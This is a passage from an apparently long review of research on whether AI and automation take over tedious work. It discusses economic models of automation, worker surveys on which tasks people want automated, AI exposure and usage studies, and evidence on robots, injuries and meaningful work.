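Each later task is harder to automate. The machine would need a quality of about 1.2 on the second task, 2 on the third and 8 on the last, because the clerk would by then be spending her whole day on that task. Firms may therefore find it best to automate several tasks at once or none. This partly supports the claim that automation removes tedious work, since giving a chore to a mediocre machine can improve the rest of a person's work. But the calculation is the same whether the first task is a chore or the clerk's favourite, so the firm starts with whichever task the machine does best.

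In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans (2026) also finds a reason for firms to automate tasks precisely because workers like them. The paper models jobs in which people voluntarily spend unpaid time on the tasks they enjoy. An employer who pays by the hour can set a price for the whole bundle of tasks, or set a paid minimum for each task and leave workers free to do more. Gans shows that the unpaid time does not save the employer money, because the two contracts cost the same in wages whenever both can produce the same pattern of work.

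Setting minimum hours for a task does not stop workers from spending more time on it than their employer wants. For example, a tutoring company might pay a teacher for ten hours of planning lessons and ten hours of marking. She loves planning and spends sixteen hours on it, but the company would prefer twelve, perhaps because the extra planning leaves her tired when she marks. The company can prevent the extra hours by using software to plan the lessons. Gans calls this reason for automating a containment motive, and it operates alongside the ordinary motives of replacing labour and expanding output.

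In the model, a sufficiently detailed salary contract, which sets one price for a whole mix of tasks, also removes the containment motive for automating. The motive should therefore matter most in hourly jobs where people choose how to divide their time. Many employers would also try something cheaper first, such as asking a teacher to plan less. The model shows that containment can be a reason to automate, but not how often firms act on it. Containment would be hard to detect in company accounts, because two jobs with the same payroll, the same automated tasks and the same AI can still differ in hours worked and in the mix of tasks.

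### Inventions that make a job feel pointless

A machine can make work worse even if the firm never buys it. In *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), workers value producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. Once they know that a machine could credibly replace them, they lose some of the second satisfaction. They do the same work as before but find it more pointless, and in that sense more tedious.

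Suppose a translator costs a firm $30 an hour, and a machine that does the same work costs its developer $32 an hour to run. The firm has no reason to switch. Then the developer demonstrates the machine in public, the translator realises the firm could manage without her, and she would need another $4 an hour to be as content as before. If her pay rises by the full $4, the firm can license the machine for $33 an hour and save $1, and the developer makes $1. But the translation now uses $32 of resources an hour instead of $30. If her pay rises by only $1, she keeps her job and bears the other $3 of the loss herself.

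The developer has therefore profited by making human work less attractive, which Gans calls a meaning externality. He separates the quality of a machine, which at least improves translations, from the publicity around it, which on its own only makes human work less appealing. The effect of publicity is strange under the cost rule, because the machine is no cheaper or better than before, and the firm adopts it only because the person has become more expensive.

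How much this matters depends on how strongly people need to feel indispensable, which Gans assumes and does not measure. Pianists are a reason for doubt. The economist Adam Ozimek points out in a conversation published by the research organisation EIG (2026) that machines have been able to play the piano for 130 years and people still do it for a living. He thinks audiences want to watch a human being and enjoy not knowing what will come next. A pianist can therefore know that machines play the piano and still feel indispensable. A translator of insurance contracts has less protection, because her customers care only about the text.

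### When unpleasant work attracts machines

Employers automate unpleasant work when they have to pay a lot to get it done. Acemoglu and Restrepo give welding and painting as examples of industrial tasks that robots made it possible to automate in the 1980s and 1990s. Both are repetitive and can expose workers to harmful fumes. An American car worker who welded or painted may also have earned a rent, meaning a wage higher than they could have earned elsewhere, so a robot could remove both an unpleasant task and a job the worker wanted to keep.

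Low wages discourage automation. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, ask why automation has so often replaced workers in the middle of the pay scale and left the simplest, worst-paid tasks to people. In their model, tasks range from simple to complex, and more skilled workers have an advantage in the complex ones. If wages at the bottom are low enough and machines for simple tasks are expensive enough, firms automate the tasks in the middle and leave the simplest and most complex ones to people.

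Suppose an hour of work on a simple task costs $18, a mid-level one $28 and a complex one $60, while machines would cost $22, $24 and $90. The firm automates only the mid-level task, because it is the only one a machine can do for less. If a minimum wage raises the lowest pay to $23, the firm automates the simple task too. It also does so if wages stay the same and machines become a quarter cheaper, since the machine for the simple task then costs $16.50. Acemoglu and Loebbing find both effects in their model, and expect low-paid workers to suffer most once automation reaches the lowest-paid tasks.

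Not all simple tasks are tedious, but many tedious tasks are simple and badly paid, which gives firms less reason to automate them. Higher wages for the people who do these tasks, through a minimum wage, a union or better jobs elsewhere, would give firms more reason to automate, but some of those people may lose their jobs. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulation, a US minimum wage of $16 an hour raises wages at the bottom but reduces total employment and output.

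A shortage of workers also raises wages. Acemoglu and Loebbing show that when fewer people are willing to do simple work, pay for it rises and firms are more likely to automate it. Ageing countries are a way to test this, because they have fewer young people to fill physically demanding jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo reported in 2021 that demographic change that raised wages led to more automation, and Hémous and colleagues found in 2025 that labour market reforms that raised wages had the same effect.

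These findings show that expensive labour encourages automation in general, but not that employers in ageing countries start with the work people most dislike, or that the machines do it well. The Japanese nursing home put its lifting robot in a closet even though the task was heavy and the country was ageing, the conditions this theory requires.

Boredom can also matter when wages are fixed, because people will put up with only so much work they dislike. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm that must keep each worker's burden below a certain level to avoid burnout and resignations. Suppose a worker can tolerate 100 points of burden a week, and each report she writes adds five points while each telephone call adds two. If a machine writes ten of her reports, the firm can give her 25 more calls without exceeding the limit. The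 firm has good reason to automate the work she dislikes more, though in this example her total burden stays the same.

In Valenzuela-Stookey's model, the firm does not know which tasks each worker dislikes, so it offers workers a menu of assignments and lets them exchange one kind of task for another. When workers' hidden preferences differ a great deal, the firm tends to give people a more even mix of the two kinds of task, since their choices help to reveal what they prefer. It may then keep some dull work for people even when a machine could do it. The main version of the model has only one employer, two kinds of task and fixed wages, so it applies better to the short run inside a firm than to a whole economy.

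### What machines are able to do

A firm cannot automate a task that no machine can do, whatever the wage. Before recent AI, this limit probably made the claim that automation removes tedious work more accurate. Programmers had to spell out every step of a task, and people can rarely explain everything they know how to do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and the economist David Autor used this to explain why computers first replaced people in routine work. Bookkeeping follows rules that a programmer can write down, but tidying a hotel room requires many small judgements that a cleaner never puts into words.

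Acemoglu and Loebbing offer their account of low wages as a complement to Autor's. The two explanations are hard to separate in the data because both imply that firms will automate the middle of the pay scale. They differ on what will happen to simple, low-paid work. If the obstacle to automating it is technical, firms will do so as soon as machines are capable, but if the obstacle is low pay, firms may not use a capable machine until it costs less than the workers.

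According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo makes a similar distinction for AI. He expects automation to be gradual if computing hardware is the constraint, which would give workers time to move to other tasks. If the constraint is what AI can do, he expects sudden changes, with large temporary wage premiums for workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do and abrupt wage falls for those whose tasks it takes over. Fortune compares these premiums to the high pay that electricians and plumbers could earn in 2026, especially on data centre projects. Under the cost rule, that high pay also increases the reward for inventing a machine that can do their work.

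## Whether the tasks AI takes over are the tedious ones

Employers who automate whatever saves the most money have no particular reason to start with tedious tasks, though those tasks might still go first. Researchers have looked for evidence by measuring four things. Some ask workers which tasks they want a machine to do. Others estimate exposure, meaning which tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. Still others use surveys and chat logs to see which tasks people use AI for, and a few use surveys to ask which tasks AI has taken over from people.

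Different measures can identify different tasks, even for one clerk. She may want to stop copying invoices, while an economist's exposure score is highest for her letters to suppliers, and she actually uses AI to fix spreadsheet formulas. Her employer has also stopped hiring a freelance translator because a program now does the translating. Any of these facts could support a headline about AI taking over office work, but only the translation, which the clerk never did, has passed from a person to a machine.

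### Computers and industrial robots

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane compared the tasks that Americans did at work between 1960 and 1998. Where computers spread, people did fewer routine tasks, such as record-keeping and repetitive assembly, and more problem-solving and complex communication. A task counted as routine if a worker could do it by following explicit rules. Such work leaves little room for choice, so much of it had the features of tedious work. But the economists had no record of how workers felt about it, and some bookkeepers surely enjoyed it.

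The evidence of relief is clearer for industrial robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American local labour markets with more and less exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (roughly the typical distance from the average) reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers. In Germany, the same increase made jobs 4 per cent less physically demanding and cut disability by 5 per cent.

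An injury rate can fall because a welder's job became safer or because the welder lost the job. The German figures come from surveys that follow the same people over time, so they are better evidence that the work itself became lighter. American places with more robots also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and worse mental health, a pattern the economists did not find in Germany. Robots therefore seem to have taken on harmful tasks in both countries, but the people who used to do those tasks did not always end up better off.

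Neither history is a safe guide to generative AI, which produces text, images and code. It can attempt a task without anyone first writing down the rules, so that old technical limit no longer pushes automation towards routine work.

### Which tasks workers want to automate

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). They took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept only those that people can do on a computer. Workers rated tasks from their own jobs by how much they would want an AI system to do each one for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job to automation.

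The average answer was above 3, the midpoint, for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. An average near 3 can mean that everyone in an occupation is lukewarm about a task, or that half love it and half hate it.

Workers who gave a rating of 3 or more also gave their reasons. In 69 per cent of these answers, they wanted to free up time for more valuable work. In 47 per cent they called the task repetitive, in 47 per cent they expected AI to improve the quality of the work, and in 26 per cent they called the task stressful. Tedium is therefore a common reason for wanting automation, but the most common is the hope of doing more valuable work, which depends on employers letting people use the freed time that way.

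Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was modest (−0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In arts, design and media, workers' average wish for automation was above the midpoint of the scale for only 17 per cent of tasks. One participant in that field wanted AI to make the workflow less "repetitive and tedious" but added, "No content creation."

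Many workers wanted help with a task without giving it up. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than a panel of 52 AI specialists thought necessary. Distrust probably accounts for some of this, since a worker can find a task tedious and still not trust a machine to do it. In short spoken interviews, 28 per cent of workers voiced fears or negative feelings about AI. The most common concern, shared by 45 per cent of that group, was that AI was inaccurate or unreliable.

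Shao and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, so their sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with computers and perhaps with automation. The answers could also be biased in the other direction, because people who fear for their jobs have reason not to admit that a machine could do part of their work.

A smaller survey measured tedium in the second sense, as work that feels pointless to the person doing it. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) builds on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who hold them consider worthless. In the survey, 202 US workers rated tasks from a list of 171 on five statements, such as that the task feels pointless or that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.

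Workers who rated a task one standard deviation more pointless had a wish to automate it that was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale (margin of error about ±0.09). The analysis held the task and the occupation constant, so it largely compares people who do the same task but feel differently about it. An employer could not learn which tasks to automate from job descriptions alone.

The tasks rated most pointless were mostly routine, such as processing loan applications. Drafting and reviewing legal documents also scored high for pointlessness, while planning fundraising events scored low. One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording vital signs as less so. In this survey, the two senses of tedious work, routine and pointless, therefore overlapped a good deal, although legal drafting shows that skilled work can feel pointless too.

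The same people rated how pointless tasks were and how much they wanted them automated, so some of the link may come from general unhappiness with a job. And if nothing would change when a worker stopped doing a task, the obvious remedy is to stop doing it, which costs less than buying software. Ghia and colleagues reply that a task can feel pointless and still serve a purpose, such as keeping a company within the law. The case for automating such tasks is strong, because the company still gets the records it needs without anyone doing the tedious work.

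### Which tasks AI could do

Which tasks workers want automated matters less if AI is better at other tasks. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, tested whether the tasks most exposed to AI are the ones people find meaningful. They measured exposure with an index that matches AI patents to task descriptions, and called a task exposed if it scored above the index's 75th percentile. To measure meaning, they had 202 workers rate tasks from a list of 171 on 33 statements, such as that the task makes them happy or requires new ideas. They then had the language model GPT-4o play a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks in the same way.

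The main analysis used GPT-4o's ratings to compare 3,179 exposed computer-based tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones. Seven of the 33 statements showed a difference that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

| Statement about the task | Exposed tasks compared with others, in points | Same result from workers' own ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Requires new ideas or creativity | +0.29 | No |
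| Makes me feel happy and positive | +0.13 | Yes |
| I am free to decide how to do it | +0.11 | Yes |
| Makes me feel socially supported | −0.11 | Yes |
| Helps me build relationships | −0.15 | Yes |
| Requires awareness of others' emotions | −0.21 | Yes |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 | Yes |

These gaps are small. A difference of 0.13 would result if 13 of every 100 exposed tasks scored one point higher for happiness and the rest scored the same. None of the five statements about pointlessness is in the list, so exposed tasks were not clearly more or less pointless than the others. This is a problem for the claim that automation removes tedious work, which depends on exposed tasks being duller than average.

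Patents are an odd way to measure exposure. A patent shows that somebody thought an invention worth protecting, and inventors may file more of them in engineering and science than in office administration, regardless of what AI could do in either. An art director's first layout sketches and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters count as exposed. In both cases AI may produce a draft that a person corrects, so high exposure does not mean the person loses the task.

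Another doubt is whether GPT-4o's ratings are biased. They differed from workers' by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than workers differed from one another. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias does not. If GPT-4o rated creative-sounding tasks as a little more pleasant than they are, that alone could produce a gap of 0.13. Ranjit and colleagues report that its ratings were more optimistic than people's in some sectors. For drafting wills, leases and contracts, its score for pointlessness was 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the workers' score was 1.93.

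To check for this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the workers' ratings of the 171 tasks. Six of the seven differences reappeared, including those in happiness and freedom, but the largest, in creativity, did not. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how much novelty their tasks require. That explanation assumes a language model rates people's jobs more accurately than they do themselves, and the simpler conclusion is that the creativity gap is unproven. The gaps in happiness and freedom are better supported, though the check on them used a small sample of tasks.

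O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared whole occupations by combining survey answers from 2.7 million people with estimates of exposure from 2013 and 2023. For each of 417 occupations, they averaged the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place.

The 2013 estimate, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, gives the probability that computers could take over an occupation. The average score for satisfaction and meaning fell from about 70 per cent where that probability was zero to 53 per cent where it was 100 per cent. The 2023 estimate, by Eloundou and colleagues, gives the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model and related software could do in half the time or less without loss of quality. The score rose slightly with this measure, from about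 60 per cent in occupations with no exposed tasks to 64 per cent in those where every task was exposed. The older estimate accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the score between occupations, and the newer one for 1 per cent.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that AI now threatens satisfying jobs as well as unsatisfying ones. But they used the same satisfaction data, from 2013 to 2015, with both Frey and Osborne's estimates and the newer ones from Eloundou and colleagues, so the change comes entirely from the estimates. Frey and Osborne considered robots as well as software, while Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and the software around them. A dull warehouse job may look safe in the newer estimates because language models can't lift boxes, though a robot might still take it over.

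Averages for whole occupations also don't show which tasks within them are exposed to AI. Teaching is a satisfying job, but software that does the marking may take over the part a teacher likes least. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that AI will mainly take over bad jobs, but it leaves open whether AI will take over the unpleasant tasks within good jobs.

### What AI developers work on

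What AI can do in a few years depends partly on what people try to build now. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, to the 844 tasks. Of these matches, 41 per cent were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate, which the researchers called a critical mismatch.

The figure is less damning than it sounds, because more than half of the tasks had an average rating at or below the midpoint. If the midpoint separates high desire from low, start-ups spread evenly over the tasks would have had about 54 per cent of their matches on the low side. The number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between the groups, so founders appear to pay little attention to workers' wishes. Most of the matches were in software development and business analysis. Research papers on AI agents (systems that carry out several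 steps on their own) came closer to workers' wishes. They clustered on tasks that workers wanted automated and that AI could not yet do well, although most of these were in computer science and engineering.

Developers also work towards benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare AI models. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) checks how well one collection of benchmarks, OLMES, fits what workers want. OLMES contains short questions on subjects including school science, mathematics and common sense. The researchers used a language model to link each question to the five work activities it most resembled. They scored those activities by how many of their tasks the workers in Shao and colleagues' study strongly wanted to automate, and by how far workers wanted to stay involved.

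The test questions very rarely covered activities that workers wanted AI to improve. For every mathematics test, another test in the collection did at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. If laboratories train models to do well on such tests, they will improve AI in ways that have little to do with relieving tedium.

This argument is weaker if skills carry over between tasks. A model that learns to reason through mathematics problems may also become better at tedious office tasks such as checking expense claims. OLMES is also only one set of tests, and developers now use many others in which an AI agent has to finish a whole job, such as repairing a program. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences reflect only part of what benefits society, because they leave out groups such as customers and scientists.

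### What people use AI for at work

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 14,000 survey responses from employed Americans between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey listed the ten most important tasks in each person's occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for.

AI use was highest in management, business, finance and computing, and for tasks like analysing data, interpreting information and writing. It was lowest in personal services and for tasks that involve manual work or dealing directly with people or equipment. Repetitiveness would be a poor predictor of where AI is used, since a lot of manual work is repetitive and a lot of analysis is varied.

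Bick and colleagues also checked how well several published exposure scores predicted actual use. Depending on the score, exposure explained 5 to 53 per cent of the differences in use between occupations and 7 to 44 per cent of those between tasks. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted, and people in jobs with a lot of autonomy used it more.

Clerical work probably includes many repetitive computer tasks that leave little choice, so low AI use there would weaken the claim that AI takes over tedious work. Bick and colleagues suggest that weaker technical skills and rules on privacy and compliance may hold back clerical workers' use of AI. People with autonomy can choose to try a new tool, and they may keep more of the benefit if they get more done. If this is right, AI spreads fastest among people who already had some control over how they worked.

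The pattern may change. Up to May 2026, AI use was still shallow in most jobs, and no task had an adoption rate above 70 per cent. Workers experienced with AI used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that the main obstacle may be learning to use it. A clerk who starts by using AI for emails may later use it for filing.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a summer 2026 survey that asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57 per cent use AI for it, compared with 46 per cent of those who analyse data, 39 per cent of those who read work documents and 25 per cent of those who maintain records, the lowest of the ten. Autor, Levy and Murnane's study found that computers had already taken over this last sort of task, so older software may already do much of the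 dull part of record-keeping.

The task names in these figures may be too broad to show whether AI is taking over the tedious work. Someone who uses AI for "analysing data" may use it to clean up a badly formatted spreadsheet and then do the interesting part themselves. Epoch AI found that AI usually does only part of a task. Even for software, only 10 per cent of the people who do the task have AI do all or nearly all of it. If workers choose which part to hand over, many may well choose the part they dislike, but neither survey reports which part AI did.

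TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* describes data on conversations with Google's Gemini assistant. Those related to car and machinery mechanics covered interpreting test results, tracing electrical faults and inspecting machinery. These tasks are more problem-solving than tedious work, but a mechanic may still welcome help with them, especially when a fault has already taken up a whole morning.

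### Tasks that AI has taken from people

Workers can use AI for a task without handing the whole task over to it. Epoch AI listed ten tasks and asked workers whether AI now does all or nearly all of any that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one task. The most common were analysing data (7.1 per cent of all respondents), reading work documents (5.7 per cent) and maintaining records (5.3 per cent).

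Record-keeping ranks last for use and third for replacement. The replacement figures are shares of everyone in the survey, while the use figures are shares of those who do the task, so record-keeping may rank higher for replacement simply because many people do it. It may also be easy to hand over completely, which would fit the idea that AI takes over dull work. But the people who answered were those who used to delegate the task. The people who did it for them may have been bored by it, or may have relied on it for their income.

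Firms' own reports also suggest that AI often helps with tasks without replacing the people who do them. According to Census Bureau figures reported by TechInformed, 18 per cent of US firms, which employ about 32 per cent of workers, were using AI in some business function around the turn of 2026. Of the firms that reported any effect on workers' tasks, at least 66 per cent reported augmentation. However, managers may prefer to describe their use of AI that way, and a firm that adds an AI tool without cutting staff can still cut them later.

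None of these surveys tests the claim directly. To do that, researchers would have to ask workers how tedious their tasks are, wait until employers had automated some of those tasks, and then compare the automated tasks with the rest.

### Where the studies conflict

Workers want to hand over repetitive and pointless tasks, but by Ranjit and colleagues' measure, the tasks AI is best suited to are slightly more enjoyable than average. Workers' wish to automate a task doesn't make AI able to do it, which may help explain a result from early 2025. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The share may also be low because those occupations are small, or because early chatbot users came mostly from a few kinds of job.

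The evidence on clerical work conflicts because researchers record use in different ways. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, ranks office and administrative support among the occupations where AI is most applicable, while Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers use it less than exposure scores predict. Researchers who study chat logs can see what a person typed but usually not the person's job. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, for example, fall under editing written material, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that list it as a task. The other users are probably people like lawyers and researchers, who edit as one step in a larger task. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. The survey is the better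 guide to who uses AI because respondents reported their jobs.

Some of the other disagreements are only about what AI can do, so the gap between workers' wishes and AI exposure cannot explain them. Shao and colleagues' AI specialists judged AI slightly more capable of the tasks that workers wanted to automate, with a correlation of 0.17. The workers in Ghia and colleagues' survey thought that AI would need less human help with pointless tasks than with meaningful ones, but by the patent index, AI is better suited to pleasant tasks. A difference between the workers can't explain this disagreement, because Ghia and colleagues and Ranjit and colleagues appear to have used the same survey. Both papers report 202 people with an average age of 42.6 who rated 171 tasks, and two researchers worked on both.

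A more likely reason is that "AI can do this" can mean either that AI does the task by itself or that it helps a person do it. The specialists and the workers were judging how far AI could do a task by itself, and the specialists thought it needed least human involvement in routine work with easily verified results. A patent can count towards a task that AI only helps with, like the art director's layouts. If this explanation is right, AI would tend to replace people in dull tasks and assist them in interesting ones, which is roughly what defenders of automation hope for.

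Software doesn't fit neatly with the hope that AI will take over the tedious tasks. In Epoch AI's survey, it is the task people most often hand over entirely or almost entirely, yet designing software can be creative work. Programmers can also run a program to see whether it works, so ease of checking may matter more than tedium in deciding which tasks people give up entirely. If so, tedious tasks would go first only to the extent that their results are easier to check.

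## The work that remains and the new tedious work

When a program takes over part of a job, somebody still has to do the rest, which may be better or worse than the part that was automated. A clerk who no longer has to copy invoices because software does it might spend the day settling disputes with suppliers, or checking the software's entries for wrong digits.

### How much skill the remaining work needs

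Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks recorded fewer transactions and reconciled fewer bank statements, and inventory clerks compiled fewer stock lists and computed fewer prices. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that the two groups fared in opposite ways, although most theories of automation predict that groups who lose similar tasks will fare similarly.

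| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to expertise, the ability to do specific tasks that most people cannot do without training. Computers took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks and left them with problems that require specialised knowledge. Computers also took over the inventory clerks' tasks that needed the most knowledge, such as noticing when an item had fallen below the government's support price, and left them with counting, stocking and weighing. Almost anyone can do those tasks, so more people could take the job and pay fell.

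The theory assumes that workers cannot drop the parts of a job they are bad at. Autor and Thompson give the example of professionals filing their own travel expenses, because only the traveller knows why she spent the money. A clerk who was slow at tracing discrepancies could once make up for it by being quick with the ledger. When the ledger work is automated, she spends her whole day tracing discrepancies. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), a plainer essay on the same research, Autor and Thompson write that this "winnows out less expert workers".

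To test the idea, they compared government lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 American occupations. They scored the expertise of each task from the words in its description, on the theory that expert words are rare in ordinary writing and appear mostly in one field, such as plumbing. In occupations that lost their less expert tasks, pay tended to rise and the number of jobs tended to fall. The opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost their more expert tasks.

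Some of the accounting clerks' 39 per cent pay rise could have come from lower-paid clerks losing their jobs. If three clerks earn $10, $12 and $17 and the first loses her job, for example, average pay rises from $13 to $14.50 although nobody has had a raise. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another explanation for the fall in clerks' numbers, which is that each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer.

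Accounting clerks fit the claim that automation removes tedious work better than inventory clerks do. Accounting clerks lost their routine work, and the work that remained called for more judgement, but nobody asked them whether they liked it better, and almost a third of the jobs disappeared. Removing routine work can also make a job duller. Inventory clerks stopped computing prices, which follows fixed rules but was probably more interesting than the box counting they were left with.

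People in the same occupation can also disagree about whether the remaining work is an improvement. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, simulate what happens when language models take over information processing in offices. Workers who chose office jobs because they were good with records leave for their next best occupation, and are unlikely to see the loss of record-keeping as a relief. Those who are better with customers or at coordinating colleagues stay, and do more of what they are good at. The model is fitted to American job histories. It indicates who would probably suit the new job, but the sizes of its effects are less certain.

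### Where the freed hours go

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* considers when the remaining work would expand to fill the working day, and when firms would need fewer people.

Part of his answer comes from the O-ring model, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. The clerk with four tasks did work worth 16 a day on her own. If a machine does one task as well as she did, she can spread her eight hours over the other three, and the value rises to about 38. If the tasks were independent, the machine would save her two of her eight hours, which she could use to produce a third more. In the O-ring model her output more than doubles, because the saved time goes into the tasks that were limiting the result. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus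 mechanism. They conclude that a worker's income can rise while a machine takes over some of her tasks, and that exposure scores, which only add up the tasks AI could do, will exaggerate how many people it displaces.

The mechanism works only if extra time keeps improving the remaining tasks and somebody wants the better result. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can spend longer on strategy, but at some point more preparation won't improve her client's case. After that, the firm can take on more clients or employ fewer lawyers.

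The task that limits output may also be dull. AI helped GitHub developers write more code, but the extra code was held up in review. If reviewing is the bottleneck, the freed hours go into reviewing, and this is a gain in the model whether or not anyone enjoys the work.

A firm may even give AI a task that people enjoy more and do better than AI does. Suppose a claims clerk copies details from a form, decides whether anything looks odd, and then files the claim. Software can do the copying and filing, but she is better at spotting oddities. Even so, passing each claim from the software to her and back may cost the firm more than her better judgement is worth. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that giving AI the whole run of steps can be the cheapest choice for a firm. They also find that AI is more likely to perform a step when it performs the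 neighbouring ones. So a firm may automate an interesting task along with the dull ones on either side of it.

Managers also decide how to divide the remaining work. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose job combined reading images with advising other doctors. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could have her both advise doctors and monitor the AI, or it could make her a full-time adviser and hire a specialist to monitor the AI all day. The total amount of monitoring might be the same, but in the second case the specialist would do nearly all of it.

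### Robots and meaningful work

Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries and 14 industries in 2010, 2015 and 2021 with figures on industrial robots in each industry. Where robots spread, workers found their jobs less meaningful and felt they had less autonomy.

According to *Robots make your work less meaningful*, the researchers' summary for Brookings, European carmakers used 629 robots per 10,000 workers in 2020, and food and drink companies used 74. The researchers estimate that if food and drink companies matched carmakers' rate, their workers' score for meaning would fall by 6.8 per cent and their score for autonomy by 7.5 per cent. They scaled the meaning score to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the drop in meaning is about a third of a standard deviation. That is noticeable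 but not dramatic, and few industries will ever use as many robots as carmakers do.

Meaning fell by a similar amount regardless of workers' education, skill or tasks. Where robots took over repetitive tasks, only the people who still had such tasks felt less autonomy than before. They may work beside a robot and do the small jobs it cannot. People who work with computers, and who probably control or program the robots, lost no autonomy. These results are averages for whole industries, which include many people who never go near a robot.

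The American evidence on injuries in warehouses is similarly mixed. In robotic warehouses, machines bring the shelves to the workers, who no longer walk miles a day and lift fewer heavy things. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with a 40 per cent lower rate of injuries severe enough to keep people off work, such as broken bones, but a 77 per cent higher rate of non-severe injuries, mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems.

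Robots raise the total number of injuries if non-severe injuries were more than about half as common as severe ones to begin with. For example, if a warehouse without robots has four injuries of each kind per 100 workers, robots would reduce the severe ones to 2.4 and raise the others to about 7.1, so the total would go from 8 to 9.5. The total is a poor guide to whether workers are better off, though, because it counts a sore wrist the same as a broken leg.

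Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) summarises their analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in robotic warehouses called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than in the older buildings. But some had to pick items two to three times as fast, and the routine was so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out". The robots seem to have made the job less physically tiring but more tedious.

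Critics of Amazon have published figures that look worse. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent more than at other sites. Engadget describes an investigation by the news organisation Reveal that put the gap at 50 per cent for 2016 to 2019. These counts may classify injuries that lead to lighter duties as serious, while Burtch and colleagues would call them non-severe. This could explain the whole disagreement only if non-severe injuries were more than three times as common as severe ones, so other differences between the sites, such as how busy they were, probably matter too. Nakajima and colleagues also cite estimates that official records miss up to 70 per cent of work injuries, and a strained wrist is probably easier to leave out than a broken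 one.

### Motivation after using AI

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both unaided. Braun (2025) reports in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that when the ChatGPT users moved on to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent.

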